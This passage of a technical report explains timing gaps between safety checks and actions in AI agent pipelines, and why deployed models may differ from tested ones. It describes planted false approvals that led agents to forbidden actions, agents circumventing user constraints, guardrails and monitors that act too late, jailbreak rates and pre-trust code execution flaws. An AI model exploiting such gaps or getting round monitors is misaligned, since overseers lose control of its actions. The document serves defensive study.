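Restoring the right rule may not be enough if the summary contradicts it. In one of Chu's tests, the summary contained a planted false approval, and the agents took the forbidden action in 53 of 142 runs. Adding the true permissions at the end of the summary reduced this only to 42 runs. Replacing the false sentence with filler reduced it to 1. Software should therefore remove claims about permission from a summary where it can, and insert the current permissions from the approval system.

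When other parts of the context change, the pipeline can repeat the affected checks. It keeps a separate digest for the system prompt, the tool definitions, the stored memory and any documents a decision relied on, and lists the checks that depend on each. In the invoice pipeline, a new email in the thread would send the payment order back to the reviewer, and a new tool description would trigger the tests for that tool. Each repeat requires a model call, a test run or someone's time. The method also misses changes in parts nobody listed, and a harmful instruction can arrive in something as ordinary as a project's guidelines.

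A monitor that follows the whole run can cover some of the remaining gaps. After the GitHub incident and others, OpenAI built a monitor that looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint, and can pause the run and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

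Such a monitor has to recognise that the conversations before and after a compaction belong to the same run. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* explains that OpenAI's system can do this and stop the run if the developer uses OpenAI's own compaction or one of two other mechanisms that link requests. Otherwise, the system can send alerts but doesn't stop the conversation automatically, so a developer who writes a custom compaction step should test whether the monitor can still stop the agent afterwards. The system doesn't cover requests made through the Chat Completions interface at all.

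## Finishing the check before the action begins

A monitor can prevent an action only if its verdict arrives before the action starts. Whether the verdict arrives in time depends on the order of the pipeline's steps. Suppose a classifier takes 900 milliseconds to judge a user's request, and the agent's model takes 600 milliseconds to write its first tool call. If both start when the request arrives and nothing holds the call back, the agent sends the call 300 milliseconds before the verdict arrives.

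| Order | First tool call leaves after | What may already have happened when the verdict arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Check, then start the agent | 1,500 ms | Nothing |
| Check and agent in parallel | 600 ms | The call left 300 ms ago and may have taken effect |
| In parallel, with tool calls held until the verdict | 900 ms | The model has written a call, but no software has executed it |
| Check an answer while showing it | No tool call | The user has read the text shown so far |
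| Check afterwards | 600 ms | The agent may have finished the whole task |

### Holding only the tool call

Checking first is the simplest order, but it delays every request by the full 900 milliseconds. Most of that delay is unnecessary, because a model that is only writing text changes nothing outside the pipeline. The model can start at once, as long as the software holds its tool calls and its answer until the verdict arrives. If the check takes $C$ and the first call is ready at time $A$, the added wait is

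$$\max(0,\;C-A)$$

which is 300 milliseconds here. It is also exactly how far the action runs ahead of the verdict in the parallel design without a hold.

Timing tests can make that parallel design look safer than it is. If the check takes 400 milliseconds on most requests and 900 on long ones, the verdict will come before the tool call in nearly every test but after it on the long requests. Switching to a faster model can also make the call come first. Holding the call works in both cases because the software waits for the verdict rather than for a fixed time.

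The saving applies to checks on the user's request, which exists from the start. A check on the tool call can't begin until the model has written the call, so it finishes at 1,500 milliseconds. That may still be acceptable, since the browser agents described earlier take 5 to 15 seconds per step and another 900 milliseconds would lengthen each step by 6% to 18%. The final comparison with the outside world has to come after this wait, because prices and permissions can change during it.

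Tools that only read also need to wait for the check, because even a web search sends its query to an outside server, and the query may contain private data. Some model providers run tools on their own servers during the model call, where the customer's software can't hold them until the check finishes. A developer who needs to make these tools wait has to turn them off or finish the check before calling the model.

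Running several checks in parallel with each other creates no gap if the pipeline waits for all of them to finish before it acts. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends running checks in parallel when they don't depend on one another, especially if they spend most of their time waiting for an outside service. Three checks of 900, 500 and 300 milliseconds then take 900 milliseconds instead of 1,700.

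### The default in the OpenAI Agents SDK

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, an input guardrail checks the user's request. By default, it runs in parallel with the model and its tool calls. OpenAI warns in the documentation that tools may already have run when the guardrail triggers. Developers can switch to a blocking mode, which starts the agent only after the guardrail finishes. OpenAI recommends blocking when starting the agent would be too expensive or risky, and parallel guardrails when speed matters more than avoiding "speculative work". That work can include a payment, so developers whose agents can send or delete data or spend money should use blocking mode or hold those tool calls until the guardrail finishes.

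The SDK can also pause a run before a sensitive tool call until someone approves the call. An application could use this pause to implement the holding design by having software approve the call once the parallel check has passed.

These input guardrails also run only for the first agent in a workflow. If a reception agent hands a request to a payment agent, the payment agent's own input guardrail never runs. Output guardrails check the agent's final output after it has made all its tool calls, so they can keep a bad answer from reaching the user but can't stop a payment the agent has already made.

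Even a blocking check gives no protection if the software treats a missing verdict as a pass. OpenAI's separate Guardrails library does this by default. If a check fails to run, for instance because a typo in its settings names a model that doesn't exist, the library reports that the check found nothing and the application continues. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe" mode, although engineers normally use that term for systems that stop when something breaks. The alternative, "fail-secure" mode, raises an error and is the better choice before any consequential action.

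### Checking text while the user reads it

Chat services usually *stream* an answer, displaying it as the model writes it. OpenAI's *Examples* for the Guardrails library includes a sample program labelled "fast", which streams the output while checks run, and one labelled "slow", which checks everything before showing it. The fast version has what Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, call an exposure window, the time in which unsafe text may already be on the screen.

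A classifier trained on complete answers does badly at judging unfinished ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Judgment to Interference* by having such a classifier judge answers token by token. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and was averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, fell from 92.75 out of 100 on complete answers to 78.60 on unfinished ones. False alarms caused the drop. The classifier flagged 7% of harmless answers when it saw them whole and 37% when it judged them token by token, since every new token gave it another chance to flag a harmless answer by mistake.

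Training on unfinished text helps a great deal. Li and colleagues' own monitor scored 97.45 and stopped harmful answers after an average of 18% of their tokens, but the test answers came from the same collection as the training data. *PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, reports that the same monitor scored 97.3 on Li and colleagues' data but averaged only 78.2 across eight data sets.

Other comparisons suggest that streaming lowers accuracy by about two points. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Zhao, Yuan and colleagues found a drop of that size between the full-text and streaming versions of their classifier. Kavumba and colleagues' streaming classifier, StreamGuard, averaged 81.9, compared with 83.6 for the best full-text classifier.

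These scores don't measure how much the user has already read. Of 813 unsafe answers, StreamGuard flagged 92.6% on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. "On time" means by the end of the sentence in which the unsafe content begins, so the user may have read most of that sentence. Of the unsafe answers PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of tokens. In a 500-token answer, that is up to 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words. Cutting off a long set of dangerous instructions after 40 words removes most of their value, but a password or a patient's name is only a few tokens long, and stopping the answer after it appears doesn't protect the person concerned.

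Reasoning text, in which a model works through a problem before answering, is harder to judge because it is long and loosely organised. In nearly 86% of ordinary answers, the Qwen3Guard classifier raised its first flag in the sentence that human annotators had marked. When the text included reasoning, the classifier detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. A service that shows users the model's reasoning therefore needs to delay that text longer before displaying it, or should not stream it.

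StreamGuard tries to flag harmful answers before the harm appears. For its training data, Kavumba and colleagues took the beginning of an answer, had four models write four continuations each, and scored how harmful the 16 results were. The classifier learned to predict the average score, so it can flag an opening that contains nothing unsafe yet but usually leads to unsafe text. But it may also stop an answer that would have turned out safe. On harmless answers chosen to resemble harmful ones, its false-alarm rate was 4.5%, about the same as that of the Qwen3Guard streaming classifier.

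### Keeping the display a sentence behind

A short buffer closes much of the exposure window. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the user sees a sentence only after a classifier has passed the answer up to that point. While the classifier runs, the model writes the next sentence into a hidden buffer. If the classifier flags the answer, the user never sees the hidden text.

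The extra delay is small because checking and writing overlap. Yu and colleagues simulated answers of 160 tokens in 16 pieces, with a 36-millisecond check per piece. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds. With the buffer, only the last check added delay, so the total was 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the model wrote pieces faster than the classifier could check them, and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds. The user also has to wait for the first complete sentence before anything appears.

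The classifier caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe answers at some point. The buffer can't take back a sentence that looked harmless alone but becomes harmful when combined with the next one. It also doesn't stop unsafe sentences that the classifier passes.

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring more than one flag. The Qwen3Guard streaming classifier requires two flagged tokens in a row. When Li and colleagues raised the required number from one to ten, the share of flagged answers that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%. Without a buffer, users also see more text before the answer stops with each additional flag required.

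A buffer also lets the pipeline repair an answer. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues combined their classifier with CARE, a system that holds back 40 tokens, discards text when the classifier flags it and has the model try again, up to five times. According to one automatic judge, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and users waited an average of 70 extra tokens. With reasoning switched on, the share rose from 43.8% to 72.0% and the wait was 101 tokens. This retry loop carries the risk described earlier on prompts that nearly always produce unsafe text.

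Streaming checks used to take a lot of compute because they needed a second large model running alongside the first. PGuard instead reads the main model's internal calculations, which reduced output speed by at most 2.3% in tests on a model with 122 billion parameters. Only someone who runs the model can install such a check, so a customer of a closed model has to use a separate classifier.

Tool calls need less of this machinery. A partial tool call has no effect, because the software executes a call only when it is complete. A streaming classifier can read the call as the model writes it, so the software has to wait only for the verdict on the last few tokens.

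### Code that ran before the trust dialog

The slowest check is usually a person's approval. The Claude Code flaw mentioned earlier let a project's code run before the user accepted the dialog about trusting it. NIST's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (October 2025) notes that the flaw could be exploited only if the user started Claude Code in an untrusted directory, which is the situation the dialog exists for. GitHub rated the severity 8.7 out of 10.

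Rashidi regards the flaw as a race between a check and an action that can start before the check finishes. The official record classifies it as code injection, which describes what the attacker gains but not the faulty order of steps. An attacker would win this race very easily, because a person needs seconds to read a dialog and a program can start in milliseconds. Clicking "no" afterwards doesn't undo anything the code has done.

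MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes another flaw that let project code run before the user had accepted the dialog, through plugins for Yarn, a tool that manages software packages. Version 1.0.39 fixed it. Rashidi lists a third flaw, CVE-2026-21852, which let a malicious project send out data, including the user's Anthropic access keys, before the user confirmed trust. Version 2.0.65 fixed that one.

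These flaws suggest that developers should treat everything a program does at start-up as a possible use, including loading plugins and contacting servers. A simple test is to put a harmless script that creates a marker file in each place where a project can start code. The tester then opens the project and leaves the dialog unanswered. If a marker file appears, the program has acted before finishing its check. In a second test, the tester should monitor network requests, because a key can be stolen without a marker file being created.

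### When a late verdict is enough

A late check can still prevent harm if the action's effects aren't final when the check finishes. The pipeline can take a snapshot before the action and restore it after a rejection. It can also *stage* the changes in a separate copy and apply them to the real data only after the action passes the check. If a step is irreversible, such as sending an email, the pipeline can delay it until the action passes.

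Rashidi's survey includes systems that make the first two practical for coding agents. One, DeltaBox, saves only what has changed since the last snapshot, which cuts saving or restoring to less than ten milliseconds. Another groups an agent's actions into units that take effect completely or not at all. In its developers' own tests, it intercepted every high-risk command and every rollback succeeded. A third, YoloFS, builds staging into the file system. Its developers reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to files and constantly approving its work. Staging lets the agent work without interruption and still lets the user inspect and correct the changes.

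For 1,000 requests, checking first adds 900 seconds of waiting in total, and holding the first tool call adds 300. By a rough estimate from DeltaBox's figures, taking a snapshot before each first call would add less than 10 seconds, and restoring ten of them after rejections would add less than a tenth of a second. For an agent that only edits files in a sandbox, the late check is clearly the better choice.

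The comparison holds only if the snapshot covers everything the action can affect. Restoring a folder doesn't recall a message or a network request. Another program may also have copied a changed file during the 300 milliseconds before the verdict. Staging prevents this because other programs can't see the staged copy. If the agent read a confidential file, its contents stay in the agent's context after the files are restored, so the software should restore the context too or end the run. The records of completed payments and used approvals have to stay outside the snapshot.

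Delayed release suits actions that nobody can undo. An outgoing email can wait in a queue for a minute, which is plenty of time for a 900-millisecond check. But if the queue sends the email after a minute whether or not a verdict has arrived, a broken classifier lets everything through. The queue should wait at least a minute before sending the email, and keep holding it if no verdict has arrived.

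A check that runs after an effect has become permanent can still stop the agent's next step and alert the people affected. It can also measure what the faster checks miss. *PGuard* tests an arrangement in which a fast check screens every answer and a slower one reviews only the answers flagged by the first. On a set of ordinary requests, the fast check flagged 0.215% of answers, and the review reduced the share blocked to 0.056%. The slower check can remove false alarms, but it can't catch harmful answers that the fast check passed. To estimate how many there are, a team can run the slower check on a random sample of the passed answers after users have seen them. If the whole sample is clean, the earlier bound for clean samples gives an upper limit on the rate of missed harm.

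## Deploying the model that was tested

In the invoice pipeline, the longest window began in March, when someone tested a reviewer model that the provider can replace at any time. A safety test before a model's release has the same weakness. The test is the check, deployment is the use, and several things can change between them:

- The weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A developer may test a *checkpoint*, a copy saved during training, and then train the model further. A customer may *fine-tune* the released model, which means training it further on the customer's own data.
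- The precision of the weights. *Quantisation* rounds them so that the model needs less memory.
- The system prompt, the sampling settings and the amount of computation the model may use per answer.
- The tools and the surrounding software.
- The safeguards, such as classifiers that block certain requests.

### Llama 4 Maverick

LMArena is a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by people's votes on their answers. In April 2025, a version of Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick took second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* explains that this version differed from the one Meta had released. Users noticed that the released model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the leaderboard.

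LMArena said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters (Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the released version to the leaderboard and changed its policies. Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that the tested one was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The article adds that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models. The released version came 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

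The leaderboard measured which answers people like, not safety, but the same mistake is possible with any published score. Many people applied the score to the released model even though Meta had entered the tested model under a different name, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental".

### Results from an earlier version

Developers usually publish their safety test results in a *system card* or *model card*. xAI ran every test in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) on a "near-final release checkpoint". The results in its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) come from the deployed checkpoint unless otherwise stated, but outside evaluators tested the model's refusals on an early snapshot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from final snapshots unless otherwise specified, but outside evaluators tested different iterations, with or without the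 training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

When OpenAI released its model o1 in December 2024, it judged that test results from an earlier version still applied. According to the system card's section *Scope of testing*, the base model was the same and the later changes were incremental, mainly improving how well o1 followed instructions and formats. The blogger thezvi objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the tested model was substantially worse than the released one. An OpenAI employee quoted there replied that progress is so fast that the company has to write more of these cards, and that the tests are meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous.

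That defence is weakest for tests of dangerous abilities. A model may fail such a test because it misread the task, and a later version that follows instructions better may pass. A low score from the earlier checkpoint can therefore make the released model look safer than it is.

The same question arises when only a setting changes. 4o4-ai reports that OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Pro as GPT-5.5 with extra parallel computation, and that it generally treats the safety results of one as "strong proxies" for the other. This is plausible for refusals but less so for dangerous abilities, since the extra computation is meant to make the model more capable. The LessWrong post *the current sota model was released without safety evals* criticises OpenAI for releasing the earlier GPT-5.4 Pro without its own system card, although that model was probably the best in the world at many tasks relevant to catastrophic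 risk.

The safeguards around a model can also differ between testing and deployment. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI attacked the model without the classifiers that protect the finished product, so the product should be harder to break than the scores suggest. A change of system prompt can instead make a deployed model less safe than its scores suggest. Anthropic found that safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, but a business that uses the model with its own system prompt can't count on the same improvement.

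### Lower precision

Chat models that run on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies, in which software has rounded each weight to one of 16 values. The copy takes up about a quarter of the original's memory. People often check that the copy still writes good answers but assume that it still refuses the same requests.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested that assumption on six small models, in 51 combinations of model and format. In ten combinations, answer quality fell little or not at all while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The largest fall was in a copy of Llama 3.2 1B quantized to 4 bits with GPTQ. Its quality score rose by 8.5 points, so a team that ran safety tests only on copies with poor quality scores would have approved it.

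Quantization can also make a model comply with fewer harmful requests. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B and a 4-bit copy on 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's refusals. The original complied with 45.0% of them and the copy with 34.8%. But the copy's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style was also 5.7 percentage points higher, so it wasn't simply better at recognising harm.

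A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B was less safe than the original in a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. The original continued into harmful content on 18.0% of requests and the copy on 24.2%, according to an automatic judge. By Kaya's own labels, the rise was 19 percentage points, with a wide interval of 6 to 33. A third model showed no significant change in either test.

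To find the cause, Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random ones of the same size. The random errors shifted the models in both directions, and these shifts averaged close to zero, so the original shifts came from the specific errors and not just from their size. Adding the real errors at half strength barely changed how well Llama predicted text but lowered its jailbreak compliance by 5.8 points. So neither the number of bits nor a text-prediction score can replace a safety test.

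The name of the format isn't enough either. Both studies tested Llama 3.2 3B with AWQ, another 4-bit method. Kadadekar found that the converted copy's refusal rate on harmful requests was 23 percentage points lower than the original's, while Kaya detected no shift in compliance with jailbreaks. The studies used different prompts and conversion software, so both results can be right.

8-bit copies look safer. Kadadekar's changed the refusal rate by at most 2.6 points according to the main judge, and none of Kaya's shifted significantly after correcting for the number of tests. Even so, the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of Kaya's prompts, in both directions. A single request that the original refuses and the copy answers is therefore weak evidence that the copy refuses less often overall. A team has to compare the two models' rates over the same large set of prompts. In one of Kaya's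 comparisons, 150 prompts were too few to detect a four-point difference.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models on two ordinary collections of instructions and answers. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, and tested the results on 440 unsafe requests. In every combination, fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful.

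The seed also mattered. In the most extreme case, the same recipe produced models that fulfilled 73% or 82% of the unsafe requests, depending on the seed. A test result therefore applies only to the trained copy that was tested, and a company that repeats its fine-tuning with the same data has a new model to test.

A company can also miss the damage if it tests only in English, or only in the languages it used for fine-tuning. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. A safety classifier then flagged 17.9% of the model's Korean answers to harmful prompts, up from 5.2%, but there was no detectable change in English. The rise in Korean was about the same when the researchers left Korean out of the training data.

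However, the classifier overstated the rise. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing which model had written them. They confirmed that more answers were unsafe, but found a rise only about 40% to 75% as large. The share of answers to harmless prompts that the classifier flagged was also 5.5 percentage points higher for the new model. Fine-tuning had apparently changed the model's style in a way that affected the classifier. A team that updates a model should therefore measure its monitor's accuracy again.

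Most of the models in these studies have 7 billion parameters or fewer. The results are good evidence that each small model should be tested before use, but they don't show how large the shifts would be in the much bigger models that leading companies serve.

### Whether a service runs the model it names

A customer who uses a model over the internet usually sees only its name and its answers. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the provider might intentionally or unintentionally be running a smaller model from the same family, a fine-tuned version, or another company's model.

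In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers of well-known models. They found 17 such services in 187 research papers and tested three of them, with eight models each. They mainly used fingerprinting, which compares a service's answers to selected questions with those of known models. Of the 24 model offerings, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. A mismatch is therefore strong evidence of substitution but not proof. It also doesn't reveal the seller's intent.

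The resold models could also give misleading safety results. On one jailbreak test, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resold versions about 0.67, so a researcher who used a reseller would have thought the official model safer than it was. On another test, a reseller's GPT-5-mini scored twice as high as the official one, though both scores were very low. These figures describe three unofficial sellers and aren't an estimate for official services.

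Official services sometimes switch models by design. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a benchmark in which Claude Fable 5 flagged some science questions as sensitive and handed them to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through a task. The switch appeared in a separate log event, not in the response. The testers therefore reported tasks with a switch separately from tasks without one. A pipeline that records only the requested model's name would miss the switch.

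A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this that scores the returned text under the claimed model. When a substitute wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged services that used only the claimed model at most 6.9% of the time. At that rate, weekly testing could produce three or four false alarms a year, so a customer should run a second test before accusing the provider. The method needs access to the claimed model's probabilities, so it is best suited to models with public weights.

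### Recording what each test covered

A developer who controls the weights can store a digest of them with every test result. The server then computes the digest of the file it loads and does not start if that digest differs from the stored one. This would catch a wrong checkpoint or an unexpected 4-bit copy.

The record of a test has to include the precision, system prompt, sampling settings, amount of reasoning, software versions, tool definitions and safeguards, as well as a digest of the weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, would have the same digest because their weights are identical, but they have different safeguards. The record should contain the settings that the test actually used, read from the running system, because these can differ from the intended settings. OpenAI had to correct GPT-6 Astra's results on a health benchmark 19 days after publication because of a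 misconfiguration.

A customer without access to the weights can request a dated version of the model, save any version name the service returns, and regularly rerun a fixed set of test prompts. These steps can reveal a change to the model but can't rule one out.

The record makes it possible to decide in advance which tests to repeat after each change. For the invoice company, the rules might be:

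| Change | Tests to repeat before use |
|---|---|
| New checkpoint or fine-tuning | All safety tests, in every language the service supports, and the monitor's accuracy |
| Lower precision | Refusals of harmful and harmless requests, compared with the original |
| New system prompt | Refusals and requests for approval, with the complete new prompt |
| More computation per answer | Dangerous abilities at the highest setting available to users |
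| New tool or payment connector | Payment tests and attempts to make the agent exceed its authority |
| Changed safeguard | Attacks on the whole system, and false alarms on ordinary requests |
| New version of the reviewer model | Its error rates on invoices with known mistakes |

Two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, so the team should also test the final combination. If the team approves a new prompt using the old model and a new model using the old prompt, nobody has tested the new model with the new prompt.

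### Proof from the hardware

An outsider may not trust the developer's own record. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose having the hardware vouch for it. Their design uses a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a computer that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. Through *attestation*, the hardware signs a statement of what the environment has loaded. An audit works like this:

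1. The auditor loads the test software and questions, and the developer loads the weights. Encryption keeps each party's material secret from the other.
2. The environment runs the tests. It publishes the result in a signed statement, together with digests of the weights, software and questions.
3. To serve users, a protected environment loads the weights again and stops if their digest doesn't match the audit.
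4. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the weights and the audit result.

The prototype ran a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B and produced about 1.8 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the full-precision model on an ordinary graphics chip. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. (The paper also gives a figure of 21.7 times, which matches the cost of an ordinary processor without the protected environment.) Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips that support this protection to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

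Attestation has its own check–use gap because the digest describes what the environment had loaded at the time of measurement. If an attacker changes the memory afterwards, the signature still refers to the original weights. Protected environments are supposed to prevent this, but researchers have found ways to attack them, and users have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Attestation also covers only what someone chose to measure. An agent's weights can match the audited ones while its tools run on an outside server whose code has changed since the audit.

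A gap can also be a deliberate part of the design. Because the protected environment may be too small for the full model, Schnabl and colleagues let a developer audit a 4-bit copy and deploy the original. The hardware proves that the copy was made from the original, and the paper treats the audit as a valid approximation. In Kaya's results, however, the original Llama 3.2 3B complied with jailbreaks 10 percentage points more often than its 4-bit copy, so an audit of the copy would have made the original look safer to its users than it was. This is a good reason to compare the two models before accepting the approximation.

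### When to test again

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the models trained with the most compute to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. For the largest developers, the report includes a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires the largest developers to explain in a published framework how they decide. Those developers therefore write the criteria for when a modified model needs a new report, and meeting the criteria doesn't require them to run any particular test.

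The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show compliance with the AI Act, goes further in its chapter on models with systemic risk. Signatories must update their report on a model when they have reason to believe that their case for its safety no longer holds. The code's examples of possible causes include further training, new tools and more computation at run time. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new risk assessment before putting the changed model on the market. But the developer still judges whether a change is important enough to require an update. Neither set of rules covers models as small as those in the quantisation and fine-tuning studies.

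Kaya's half-strength errors show why that judgement is difficult. The change looked negligible by the usual technical measure but altered the model's response to jailbreaks. A developer often can't tell whether a modification is substantial for safety without running at least a short test.

Running every test after every change isn't realistic. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card, the company used more than 700,000 A100-class GPU-hours to search for jailbreaks that work on any request. That is about a month on 1,000 GPUs, and it was only one part of the testing.

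Delaying updates can also make a model less safe for its users, because many updates are fixes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant responded safely to 91.3% of a set of difficult prompts about violent crime at launch, 95.9% after an update in May and 96.7% after another in June. If each update had waited for months of tests, users would have kept the weaker version for longer. But updates don't always improve everything. At launch, GPT-5.5 Instant did better than GPT-5.3 Instant on violent crime but slightly worse on extremism, at 92.5% compared with 94.3%.

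Publishing results for updates is feasible, at least for a large company. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists two documents about updates to GPT-6 Luna dated October 2026. A reasonable compromise is to run the same several hundred prompts through the old and new versions after every change, and to repeat the expensive tests when the results shift or the change could add dangerous abilities. The set needs new prompts from time to time, because developers may otherwise train their models to do well on it.

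For an urgent fix, a team can run the short comparison, release the new version to a small share of users and keep the old one ready. If something goes wrong, the team should restore the whole recorded configuration. Restoring only the old weights while keeping the new system prompt could create another untested combination.
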